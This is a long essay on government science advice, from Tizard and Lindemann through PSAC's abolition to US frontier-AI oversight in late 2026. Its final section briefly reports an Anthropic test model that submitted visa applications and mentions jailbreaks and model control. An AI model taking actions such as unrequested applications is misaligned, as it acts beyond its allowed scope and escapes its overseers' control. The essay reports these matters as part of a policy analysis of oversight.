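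At the time, air defenders detected aircraft by listening for their engines, which gave little warning. Early in 1935 Wimperis consulted Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio researcher, who thought radio waves could locate aircraft. The Treasury allowed £12,300 for the first year's work, according to the RAF's *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force*. By the end of July, Watson-Watt's small team could detect known aircraft up to 39 miles away.

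Controllers still had to turn radar readings into directions for fighter pilots. In 1936, a few RAF officers and one scientist began experiments at Biggin Hill airfield at Tizard's suggestion. Over about two years they developed the interception method that Fighter Command used in the Battle of Britain. Other scientists studied the radar operators and found that airmen with six months' practice operated radar better than the scientists did. In 1939 the head of Fighter Command, Hugh Dowding, asked for a permanent scientific section at his headquarters. This was the start of operational research, the scientific study of how forces use their equipment.

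### Lindemann's year on the committee

Lindemann had been Tizard's friend since their student days in Berlin and was godfather to one of his sons. *Gentlemanly professionals within the Civil Service* (Chaston, 1997) describes how Lindemann joined the committee in July 1935 and soon fell out with the other members. He wanted more work on detecting aircraft by their heat and on aerial mines, which would hang from parachutes in a bomber's path. The others doubted both ideas but supported experiments. Lindemann also objected at first that an enemy could jam radar, a reasonable concern, since both sides jammed radar during the war.

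Churchill, then a critic of the government, sat on the higher committee that received Tizard's reports. Lindemann passed him complaints, and in June 1936 Churchill circulated a paper attacking the slow progress on aerial mines. Tizard wrote to Lindemann that "the only effect of your actions is to retard progress" (letter reproduced in the Churchill Archives Centre's *Lindemann clashes with the Air Defence Research Committee*). In July Hill and Blackett resigned. The air minister then re-formed Tizard's committee without Lindemann, and Hansard (1937) lists the radio specialist Edward Appleton as a member. Notes on Appleton's first meeting record a "much better discussion".

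Lindemann had some reason to be impatient. The air minister had blocked a recommendation for frequent interception exercises, and officials took fifteen weeks to settle a senior post for Watson-Watt. Even Rowe suggested that Churchill could make a scandal of the missing exercises. But Lindemann could not persuade the other scientists to change their priorities, so he used a politician to put pressure on them. Removing him helped the committee because the majority was right about radar. If the majority had chosen the wrong device, his removal would have left the committee without its most persistent critic.

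### The bombing paper of March 1942

When Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, Lindemann gained great influence and Tizard lost most of his. By early 1942 the Royal Navy wanted long-range bombers to protect shipping, and members of Parliament were asking whether bombing Germany was worthwhile. On 30 March Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill an estimate of what the bombers could do.

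Lindemann began with German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, where each ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area had made 100 to 200 people homeless. An average British bomber would fly about 14 missions before the Germans destroyed it and would carry three tons per mission, or roughly 40 tons in all. Lindemann expected factories to produce 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, which together could drop 400,000 tons. If half of that fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, most of their 22 million people would lose their homes, which he thought would break the spirit of the German people.

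Tizard accepted Lindemann's method but disputed his assumptions. The production program provided for only 8,115 suitable aircraft, and factories usually delivered no more than 85 percent of such targets. Lindemann had also assumed that every bomber would fly until the Germans destroyed it, which would leave Bomber Command no larger than before. Tizard halved the estimated bomb tonnage to account for both points. He also expected only a quarter of the bombs to hit the towns.

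The table shows the completed calculation for both men. The last row allows for bombs hitting houses already destroyed. If bombs fall at random, the share of people who lose their homes is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the simple total in the row above divided by 22 million.

| | Lindemann | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers built by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons dropped | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Share hitting the towns | 50% | 25% |
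| Tons hitting the towns | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| People losing homes, simple total | 20–40 million | 5–10 million |
| People losing homes, allowing for overlap | 13–18 million | 4–8 million |

Tizard's inputs overturned Lindemann's conclusion. Overlap alone would not have done so, since most of the towns' people would still have lost their homes. In *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42*, Tizard (1942) concluded that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. Blackett, working separately, thought Lindemann's estimate was six times too high.

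Lindemann replied that he had used round numbers partly to spare Churchill the arithmetic, and that even the smaller attack Tizard estimated would be "catastrophic" for Germany. Tizard agreed that it would do great damage. He told the air minister that he did not fundamentally oppose the bombing, but thought it would need a much larger force to be decisive and that Britain might lose the war at sea in the meantime.

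Lindemann should have been more careful about bombing accuracy. An inquiry he started in 1941 had found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. He was counting on new navigation equipment, but its value in combat was still uncertain. His claim about morale was also weak. He cited "signs of strain" in Hull, but the zoologist Solly Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal, who were studying the raids on Hull and Birmingham, reported in April that they had found anxiety but no mass antisocial behavior and no measurable effect on health.

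After the war, C. P. Snow said the bombing survey had found Lindemann's estimate ten times too high, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960). A rough check gives a somewhat smaller error. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 7.5 million Germans lost their homes and that nearly a quarter of the 2.7 million tons of Allied bombs fell in attacks on large cities. That is about 12 people made homeless per ton dropped in those attacks. Lindemann estimated 50 to 100 per ton, after allowing for half the bombs to miss, which is four to nine times as many.

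Bomber Command also dropped only about 200,000 tons in 1942 and 1943 combined, so even Tizard had overestimated the tonnage. German morale did not collapse, and arms production rose until the middle of 1944. The bombing did force Germany to keep fighters and guns at home, a benefit that neither Tizard nor Lindemann had included in his calculation.

### Why the policy went ahead

The Air Staff had already chosen to bomb cities, directing Bomber Command on 14 February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann's paper, to concentrate on the morale of German civilians. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, found only slight differences between Lindemann's tonnage and an earlier Air Ministry estimate, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough.

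In 1942 Britain could not yet invade France and had few ways to attack Germany other than bombing. The Soviet Union wanted help, and British factories were already building the bombers. The air minister and the head of the RAF called Lindemann's calculations "simple, clear and convincing", but warned Churchill that the result depended on half the bombs hitting their targets.

In April the government asked a judge, John Singleton, to estimate what bombing would achieve over the next 6, 12 and 18 months. In his May report, Singleton listed the uncertainties but did not choose between the estimates, so both sides quoted it. Ten days later, about a thousand bombers attacked Cologne and heavily damaged a third of the city. The raid did more than any calculation to secure Bomber Command's future. Lindemann's paper probably helped Bomber Command keep some aircraft that the Navy wanted, but the government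 would almost certainly have bombed German cities without the paper.

### Snow's warning and his critics

In his 1960 Harvard lectures, Snow presented the dispute as a warning about secret advice. He said officials had "squashed" the minority view and called Tizard a defeatist. A prime minister who knows little science and trusts only one scientist cannot easily tell when that scientist is wrong. Snow thought even an excellent scientist should not have that much power. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics* quotes his reply to his critics, in which he wrote that "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again".

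Several writers thought Snow had been unfair to Lindemann. The physicist R. V. Jones replied to Snow in a series of newspaper articles, cuttings of which are in the Zuckerman Archive's *CSA. Correspondence with and concerning C.P. Snow*. Jones denied that Lindemann had opposed giving radar high priority, and said that Lindemann's written minority report had complained that it was getting too little. Jones had worked on infrared detection in Lindemann's laboratory, so he was well informed but not neutral. Snow conceded that Lindemann might have recognized radar's importance from the start, but maintained that he had almost ruined its development by putting his own devices first. Chaston, who is also critical of Lindemann, calls Snow's portrait of him "prejudicial and rather batty".

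Langworth correctly points out in *Frederick Lindemann*, a defense of Churchill, that the bombing policy came before Lindemann's paper and that Churchill heard from other scientists. Tizard and Blackett read the paper and objected within weeks, so Lindemann did not have the absolute control that Snow's word "overlord" suggests.

Snow was nonetheless right that Churchill gave Lindemann's opinion far more weight than Tizard's. A small committee with both men on it might have told Churchill that the bombing would likely make between about 4 million and 18 million people homeless, depending largely on how many bombs hit the towns. He might still have approved the bombing, but he would have known which assumption to check before refusing aircraft to the Navy.

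### Tizard after the war

Late in the war Tizard led a scientific study of future warfare, but Churchill refused to give him information about the atomic bomb. In 1946 the Labour government made him the first chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence. He chaired the Defence Research Policy Committee, where scientists and senior officers set priorities for military research.

Tizard doubted that Britain could afford the full range of modern weapons. In a 1949 minute he wrote, "We are not a great power and never will be again", and warned that behaving like one would ruin the country. He thought Britain should leave atomic weapons to the United States, but a few ministers had secretly decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb. His permanent post gave him a regular place in defense planning, but he did not have much influence on this decision, the most important one, and his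 committee had little say over the project. Britain tested the bomb in 1952, the year he left.

### Zuckerman and tactical nuclear weapons

Zuckerman, a zoologist, became chief scientific adviser in 1960. After the 1942 survey, he had led teams that studied bomb damage in Sicily and France. He kept his professorship of anatomy at Birmingham, so he could return to university work if ministers lost patience with him.

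NATO planned to use short-range nuclear weapons to stop a larger Soviet army in Europe. Zuckerman examined war games and found that the two sides would use hundreds of these weapons within days, mostly on the territory NATO was supposed to defend. For example, three hundred 20-kiloton bombs, each with a destructive radius of about one nautical mile, would devastate about 940 square nautical miles if the areas did not overlap. At West Germany's average population density in 1961, more than 700,000 people would live in that area, and fallout could kill many others farther away.

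He also argued that commanders could not control such a battle. They would lose troops, communications and knowledge of the enemy's position within hours, and each side would have strong reasons to use larger weapons. Zuckerman told NATO officers this in 1961 and published the argument the next year, but NATO kept thousands of the weapons in Europe. Supporters could reply that the weapons were meant to prevent a war, and that uncertainty about escalation might itself deter an attack. This was a serious argument for having some of them, but it did not show that NATO could use them to defend Germany.

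### Canceled weapons and the service chiefs

Zuckerman's main ally was Lord Mountbatten, the chief of the defense staff, for whom he had worked during the war. Both wanted a stronger central ministry that could choose between the plans of the Army, Navy and RAF. The government created one in 1964. The service chiefs, who lost some of their independence, distrusted the partnership.

The government canceled several major projects while Zuckerman was adviser. It canceled Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile, in April 1960, too soon after his arrival for him to deserve much credit. He had more influence against Blue Water, a short-range nuclear missile for the Army, which ministers canceled in 1962. He also doubted Skybolt, an American missile that British bombers were to carry. But the government kept depending on it until the Americans canceled it in December 1962, and then had to negotiate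 hurriedly for Polaris submarine missiles.

Zuckerman and Mountbatten also opposed the TSR-2, an RAF strike aircraft that the government canceled in 1965. Mountbatten, an admiral, had promoted the Navy's Buccaneer as an alternative, so RAF officers had reason to question his neutrality. Rising costs would have endangered the TSR-2 anyway, but the two men's opposition gave ministers expert support for ending it.

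Zuckerman also advised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan on a nuclear test ban. He worked closely with Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and joined the British delegation in Moscow for the final talks in July 1963. He had wanted a complete ban, which the American PSAC panels had studied since 1958, and later blamed weapons laboratories for helping to prevent one.

Zuckerman developed this complaint in *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982), arguing that military commanders seldom invent the requirement for a new nuclear weapon. Instead, scientists in the laboratories propose an improvement, then persuade officers and politicians that the country needs it. The other side's scientists respond, and their work becomes a reason for the next proposal. Edward Teller's promotion of the X-ray laser fits this pattern well, but the missile gap fits it less well because much of the pressure came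 from Air Force analysts, a missile company's executive and politicians. Laboratories were an important cause of the arms race, but they needed officers and politicians who wanted the weapons they proposed.

### What a permanent post gained and lost

Unlike PSAC's part-time members, the British adviser worked inside the ministry, could question a project before officials had committed to it, and could raise it again when costs rose. The post also survived changes of government and outlasted PSAC.

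But the adviser was one person, working for the minister whose department he had to criticize. Zuckerman could publish his doubts about tactical nuclear weapons while in office, but he did not fully attack the laboratories until more than ten years after he left the ministry. PSAC's chairman had a similar conflict, though he discussed most findings with colleagues whose main jobs were elsewhere. The British adviser also had committees, but many of their members were officers and officials with their own programs to defend. The adviser now has a program to defend too, because the post is responsible for a defense research budget of more than £1 billion.

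## Public dissent and the end of PSAC

Solly Zuckerman waited until long after he had left the ministry to attack Britain's weapons laboratories in full. Some American advisers publicly opposed the president's plans while still advising him. In January 1973 Richard Nixon decided to close the White House science office and do without PSAC, which many scientists saw as revenge.

### Discretion or disclosure

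Advisers have a respectable argument for keeping quiet. A president who expects his advisers to criticize him in public will consult them less, so an adviser who speaks out may lose the chance to stop the next bad project, and a more compliant scientist may take his place. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, wrote in *Presidential Science Advising* (1974) that he found it "difficult to see" how anyone could combine confidential work for a president with public opposition to policies the president had already chosen. Kistiakowsky himself testified against missile defense in 1969, but that was years after he left his White House post.

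In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) rejected the usual reasons advisers gave for staying silent. Some advisers compared themselves to lawyers, with the president as their client. The two physicists replied that a science adviser's client is the country. They added that the comparison treats Congress and the public as the president's opponents in a case where he has hired nearly all the lawyers. Other advisers said that voters had made the president responsible for policy, but voters cannot judge his decisions if officials mislead them about the facts.

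Primack and von Hippel also thought advisers overestimated the influence they were saving for later. An adviser knows how hard the current fight is but still has high hopes for the next one, so he can always find a reason to wait. They proposed that advisers speak out when a policy might threaten public health and welfare, and when officials impair public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information.

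Deciding what threatens public welfare is partly a political judgment, as it was for the committee that opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The rule about misrepresentation is easier to defend, because other people can compare an official's statement with the report. But if the report is secret, an adviser who corrects an official must either reveal it or ask the public to trust him. In the cases Primack and von Hippel studied, advisers directly contradicted officials only when the officials had misquoted them by name, as in the missile defense hearings.

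### The supersonic transport

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were already developing one, the Concorde. A supersonic aircraft creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as an explosive boom. They hear it across a strip tens of miles wide, along the whole supersonic part of the flight. Engineers measure the boom as a jump in air pressure, in pounds per square foot.

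The SST became much heavier and louder as Boeing tried to make it economical (Primack and von Hippel 1974, *The Supersonic Transport*).

| | Kennedy's 1963 objectives | Later design |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Boom while cruising | Under 1.5 pounds per square foot | 2 |
| Boom while accelerating | Under 2 pounds per square foot | 3.5 |
| Engine noise at the airport | No more than existing jets | Far more than any existing jet |

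In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration subjected Oklahoma City to sonic booms averaging only 1.3 pounds per square foot, eight times a day for five months. When the tests ended, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster.

A note in *Advice and Dissent* estimates the sonic boom damage from regular supersonic flights over the whole country. It assumes that 400 aircraft each fly 10,000 miles a day at supersonic speed and that the boom covers a strip 50 miles wide, with 60 people per square mile. That makes 12 billion personal exposures a day, or more than 4 trillion a year. Damage awards after earlier tests came to about $600 per million exposures, which implies $2.6 billion a year. The National Bureau of Standards counted the population differently and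 got $222 per million, or about $1 billion a year. Both estimates are rough, but even the lower one would have been a large cost for an airliner whose profitability was already in doubt.

Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport (SST) when he took office in 1969. Panels of government officials found that most people would consider the sonic boom intolerable and that the threat of competition from the Concorde was fading. A group of outside experts under Richard Garwin, then a member of PSAC, went further and recommended "termination of the development contracts". Nixon still announced in September that the program would continue, because he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport. His administration promised that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the country.

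Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had opposed the SST during the reviews. In April 1970 he wrote that he now shared the president's faith in American industry, and told a congressman, "I am a soldier." That month he wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that Garwin's report was highly critical of the program. This misled Reuss, who could not read the report himself, and it went beyond accepting a decision, which a president can reasonably expect of an adviser.

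DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, so congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. Garwin gave his own analysis instead of releasing the report, and described how the government had relaxed the contract each time Boeing missed a requirement. He also said that one SST would make as much noise on takeoff as 50 jumbo jets that met the new noise limit. The SST's noise level of 125 decibels was 17 above the limit of 108, which does mean about 50 times the sound energy. But people hear an increase of ten decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the SST would have sounded about three times as loud as one of those jumbo jets.

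The House approved money for the SST by 176 votes to 172 in May 1970. The Senate voted against the funding in December, by 52 to 41, and Congress ended the program in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion on it.

Garwin's testimony helped, but it is hard to say how much. Reuss had obtained the officials' unfavorable review in 1969, but Congress still approved the money that year by a wide margin. The main change in 1970 was that the environment became a national issue and voters began asking candidates about the SST. Primack and von Hippel, who wanted more scientists to campaign in public, thought William Shurcliff, a former assistant to Vannevar Bush, was perhaps the most effective scientist. Shurcliff ran a group of about 4,000 opponents from his home and used only public information. Garwin, by contrast, had learned some of what he knew as a government adviser, and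 that role also brought his views more attention.

### The lawsuit over Garwin's report

Two environmentalists, Gary Soucie and Lloyd Tupling, sued the White House science office for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. A trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the report belonged to the president and that the office was part of his staff, not an agency covered by the act. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him on 13 April 1971, in *Soucie v. David*. The defendant, Edward David, had succeeded DuBridge in 1970.

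The judges reasoned that the office did more than advise the president. When Kennedy made it a permanent agency in 1962, it took over the job of evaluating federal research programs, and Congress had expected this to give lawmakers more information. The report was therefore an agency record. The government could still withhold advice and recommendations, but usually not purely factual findings. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide what the government had to disclose.

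Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with the result but warned that without confidentiality, advice to officials may not be "as frank and honest as the public good requires". The distinction between facts and advice partly meets this concern, although Garwin's choice of facts was part of his argument. The government released the report in August, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971). By then Congress had cancelled the SST. The ruling mattered more for the future, because a president who asked the science office for a study could no longer be sure of keeping its findings secret.

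### Vietnam, missile defense and trust

Presidents had begun to distrust their scientists before the SST dispute. Kistiakowsky writes that Lyndon Johnson learned PSAC had little enthusiasm for his escalation of the Vietnam War, and that the committee had virtually no access to him in about his last two years in office. According to Simmons, Johnson was furious that his science adviser, Donald Hornig, supported programs that helped "draft dodgers" stay in graduate school. Johnson reportedly threw a tantrum when Kistiakowsky cut ties with the Defense Department over the war.

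The missile defense debate worsened relations under Nixon. In 1969 a senator challenged Defense Secretary Melvin Laird to name independent scientists who supported the administration's plan, and Laird sent a list of eight. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that senators invited four of them to testify. One declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three testified in favor of the plan, but none tried to answer the critics' technical objections.

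That year DuBridge recommended Franklin Long, a chemist who opposed the missile defense system, to run the National Science Foundation. Nixon offered Long the job, withdrew the offer after his political staff objected, then offered it again, and Long refused. The foundation mainly paid for basic research, so the staff's objection suggests they judged scientists by their politics even for posts that had little to do with weapons.

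### The decision of January 1973

On 26 January 1973 Nixon sent Congress *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973*, which abolished the science office from 1 July. The plan did not include PSAC, because the committee had no basis in statute and Nixon could let its membership lapse.

The director of the National Science Foundation, Guyford Stever, took over the office's duties and the title of science adviser. Nixon said he would rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on weapons. In special cases, he might ask for an independent study through the National Security Council or Stever.

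Nixon said in his message that he wanted a smaller White House staff and that the departments had become better at managing research. He expected to save more than $2 million a year by closing the science office and another White House body, the National Aeronautics and Space Council. He did not mention the SST, missile defense or any adviser's public statements.

James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, objected that Stever reported through the Treasury secretary and did not deal with defense. He also doubted that the Defense Department could judge its own weapons impartially. The National Science Foundation was also a poor substitute because the White House budget office controlled its money, so Stever had to be careful about disagreeing with the office.

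### Punishment or reorganization

Several people who knew the system thought dissent had contributed to the decision to end PSAC. Kistiakowsky listed PSAC members' public disagreement among the causes, and Simmons called PSAC's role in the SST fight "most damaging". A Ford White House memo from August 1974 (Whitehead, 1974) recommended that the president hear from people outside the "academic physicist-dominated science establishment". That attitude probably predated Ford. But Nixon kept PSAC for almost two years after losing the SST vote, and David had campaigned loyally for the aircraft. If Nixon had only wanted to punish disloyal advisers, he could have replaced them.

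PSAC had also lost most of its defense work, a decline that began under Kennedy, years before the public disputes. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, insisted that all technical information on defense reach the president through him, and he eventually assembled his own consultants. By 1973 Nixon could therefore abolish PSAC without losing advice he used. That made the decision easier but does not explain it, since Johnson had also ignored the committee without closing it.

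Vice President Nelson Rockefeller gave a different explanation in *Re-establishing a Science and Technology Advisory Apparatus* (1975), a memo to President Ford. He wrote that the science office had become a "special pleader" for scientists and often the president's critic. Rockefeller was offering Ford ways to restore a science adviser, so he had little reason to exaggerate the old office's faults, though he gave no examples.

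There is some evidence for his charge. In 1971 William Magruder, who had run the SST project, led a White House effort to find new technology programs. The proposals from inside and outside the government came to more than $1 billion, and the budget office cut them to about $20 million. Simmons says that the science advisers seemed able to suggest only more spending on existing projects. But science advisers had also told Nixon to cancel a large aerospace program, which a lobby for science would not have done.

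The plan also abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which Nixon's vice president chaired. Neither was known for opposing Nixon, so the reorganization was not just a way to remove critics. Kistiakowsky quotes Nixon's domestic adviser, John Ehrlichman, as saying that he needed "no policy advice, only facts". A White House run on that principle had little use for independent scientists, even if they kept their disagreements private.

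The reorganization best explains the timing, and PSAC's earlier losses explain why it was easy to remove. Dissent probably explains why Nixon and his staff did not want to save it.

RAND, JASON and the Defense Science Board all survived, most likely because each did work that a department with a large budget still wanted, whereas PSAC depended on the president alone. The Defense Science Board was part of the Pentagon, and JASON changed contractors in 1973 without losing the Defense Department's support. RAND is the best comparison because the Air Force still wanted its work even though Daniel Ellsberg had embarrassed the government far more than Garwin had.

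### What Congress created

In October 1972 Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and its advice to be free from improper influence by special interests or the officials who appoint the committee. Committees must have a charter, announce their meetings, usually hold them in public, and make their papers available. Most expire after two years unless the government renews them.

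These rules addressed weaknesses in PSAC, whose members in 1958 included neither of the best-known scientific opponents of a test ban. But the act does not define balance, so the officials who choose the members still have a lot of discretion. They can also close meetings on secret subjects, as the Defense Science Board often did. The act generally does not cover contractors such as RAND and JASON.

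National Academy of Sciences committees made up nearly half of the executive branch's science advisory system, according to *Toward an Open Advisory System* (1974), another chapter by Primack and von Hippel. After one committee produced a misleading report on sonic boom damage, the Academy set up a group to review committee reports before publication. The reviewers stopped some obviously biased reports from being published in their original form.

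Skolnikoff and Brooks proposed keeping general science policy relatively open but letting the president's own advisers speak in private. Otherwise, they argued, lobbies could block an option before the president had considered it. The law that President Ford signed on 11 May 1976 allows a similar arrangement. It created the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whose director needs Senate confirmation and must testify if Congress requires it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may also appoint the director as his assistant, a role in which the director can decline to testify about confidential advice. But the law cannot make a president listen, and the office has much less influence under some presidents than others.

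Congress also wanted its own experts, so in 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which began work late the next year. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. Staff supervised studies by universities and research organizations, and most of the reports were public. When the office doubted that SDI's software would work, Congress and the public could read its reasons. Its experts were therefore less likely than PSAC's members to have to choose between keeping quiet and breaking a confidence.

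The board's balance did not protect the office when control of Congress changed. Republicans won both houses in the 1994 elections and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Critics said the office's reports took too long and repeated work done elsewhere. Some studies did arrive too late for a vote, but closing the office saved only about $20 million a year, and no other congressional agency had as many technical specialists. Congress ended its funding in 1995 without repealing the law that created it.

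## Who advises US officials on frontier AI in late 2026

Seventeen years after PSAC ended, George H. W. Bush restored an outside science council to the White House, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Each later president has set up his own version by executive order, so a president can end it as easily as Nixon ended PSAC. Officials can also get technical opinions on frontier AI from a testing center in the Commerce Department, from the National Academies, and from private evaluators who work inside the AI companies.

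Other sources of advice have shrunk. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that since Trump took office, the government has dismissed hundreds of experts who volunteered to advise it on research.

### PCAST and its members

Trump restarted PCAST in January 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a council of up to 24 members that will give the president "evidence-based recommendations". The members are volunteers. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes their main purpose as recommending ways of "strengthening American leadership in science and technology". The council can still report on dangers, but its starting point is how to keep the US ahead.

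The White House took fourteen months to appoint anyone to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). According to NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council*, two dozen House Democrats complained in early 2026 that the White House was not being open about the process and asked for a formal report on PCAST's plans. About a month later, on 25 March, the White House named the first 13 members.

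Eight of them come from companies that develop AI models, supply computing power for them, or invest in the industry. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Sergey Brin co-founded Google. Jensen Huang's Nvidia and Lisa Su's AMD sell chips, and Michael Dell's company sells servers. Larry Ellison and Safra Catz lead or have led Oracle, which rents out computing power. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist. Four others have run companies in nuclear fission, fusion, farming technology and cryptocurrency. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing.

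In Trump's first term, by contrast, eight of the 15 people who served on PCAST were university scientists, according to Taylor (2026), *White House Announces PCAST Members*. Of the seven from industry, only two were chief executives, and the other five ran research or technology for their companies. The White House said in March that it would soon appoint more members. Eleven seats were still open. If university scientists filled all of them, they would make up half the council, a slightly smaller share than in Trump's first term.

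In October 2026 a new task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed to commission PCAST to write a report on AI risk. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and "model control and accountability". It was not public by early December.

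There is a good case for including industry on such a council. Companies do most of the research on frontier models, and their staff know things that professors can only guess at, such as how much computing power the next model will use and which safeguards have failed in testing. PSAC also had members from industry, and it still criticized a missile defense system that the employer of two members was developing. But the need for technical knowledge mainly supports appointing people who run research. A chief executive may know less about why a safeguard failed than the engineer who built it, and also has a duty to shareholders.

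The conflict of interest here is unusually direct. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI met Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Two of the signers, Zuckerberg and Huang, now belong to a council that must advise on whether companies like theirs can keep their models under control. Brin's old company, Google, also signed.

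Excluding a member from decisions about his own company would not solve this, because most of the members' companies would gain from a finding that voluntary measures are enough. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the leading models, have nobody among the 13, so they could reasonably complain that competitors and suppliers are judging them.

None of the 13 is known mainly for work on biosecurity or on controlling AI models. PCAST could bring in specialists, as PSAC did for its panels, and the report may then depend more on the specialists than on the members. PSAC showed its independence when it published seismic data that hurt its own case for a test ban. PCAST has not yet faced a comparable test on AI. A report that recommended outside checks on Meta's or Google's models would be good evidence of its independence.

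### The Super Intelligence Force

In September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) describes the order and the task force he announced on 4 October. None of the task force's four leaders has made a career as a scientist. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to be a managing partner at Andreessen's firm.

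The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the president wanted a group to make sure "we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and to put the American people's interests first (quoted in Political Wire, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, 2026). The officials have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts the period from 15 October, when they held their first official meeting and adopted a charter, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027. In early December, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) still treated the assessment as unfinished.

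In the meantime, Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and "jailbreaks" (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The officials' first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to Stan, the officials warned AI companies not to report such incidents late, respond weakly or avoid responsibility. But the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

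Clayton can see secret intelligence about other countries' AI work, and Ferguson's agency can sue companies. Outside scientists usually can't do either, and they often misjudge what a government can carry out. If the four officials agree that something is urgent, they can probably get it done faster than any advisory board could.

They are not outside advisers, though, because the president can dismiss them and they are carrying out the policy they have to assess. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the September accord. If the accord proves too weak, Clayton will have to tell Trump that an agreement Trump has praised as "morally binding" does not work. Vannevar Bush's wartime office had the same problem in assessing its own weapons. Michael has a further interest because he is responsible for getting AI into the armed forces quickly.

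The task force plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). These groups may give the officials new information, but the officials will choose whom to believe and what to pass on, and the president may not learn from their report that anyone disagreed. PCAST's risk report is the only formal outside advice the task force is known to have requested, which makes the choice of PCAST's members even more important.

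### CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, is responsible for testing AI models. PCAST and the task force do not test them. Until this autumn, CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation might measure how well a model can break into a computer network.

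The government has done similar work on other products for decades. For example, federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set safety standards that manufacturers have to meet. CAISI has much less power, because it depends on AI companies agreeing to share their models and cannot order them to fix the problems it finds.

It is also very small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That is only slightly more than the Pentagon spends on its new advisory board, whose members mostly read, meet and write. A testing center also has to pay for computing power and for engineers whom AI companies want to hire.

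In April 2026 the center's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months. Since then the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also been the center's acting director. The center stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

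In October The Information reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy and co-chairs PCAST. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited the two men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

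Supporters of the move think it could give the center more prominence and perhaps a bigger budget. They can point to PSAC, whose members gained most of their influence after Eisenhower moved them into the White House. The people who decide federal AI policy are now in the White House too, so test results from another department may reach them late or not at all.

Critics fear that political staff will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry or contradict the president. They have reason to worry. Most PSAC members had university or company jobs to go back to, but CAISI's staff work for the government full time, so an evaluator who reports that a popular American model is dangerous may be contradicting the official who decides his next assignment.

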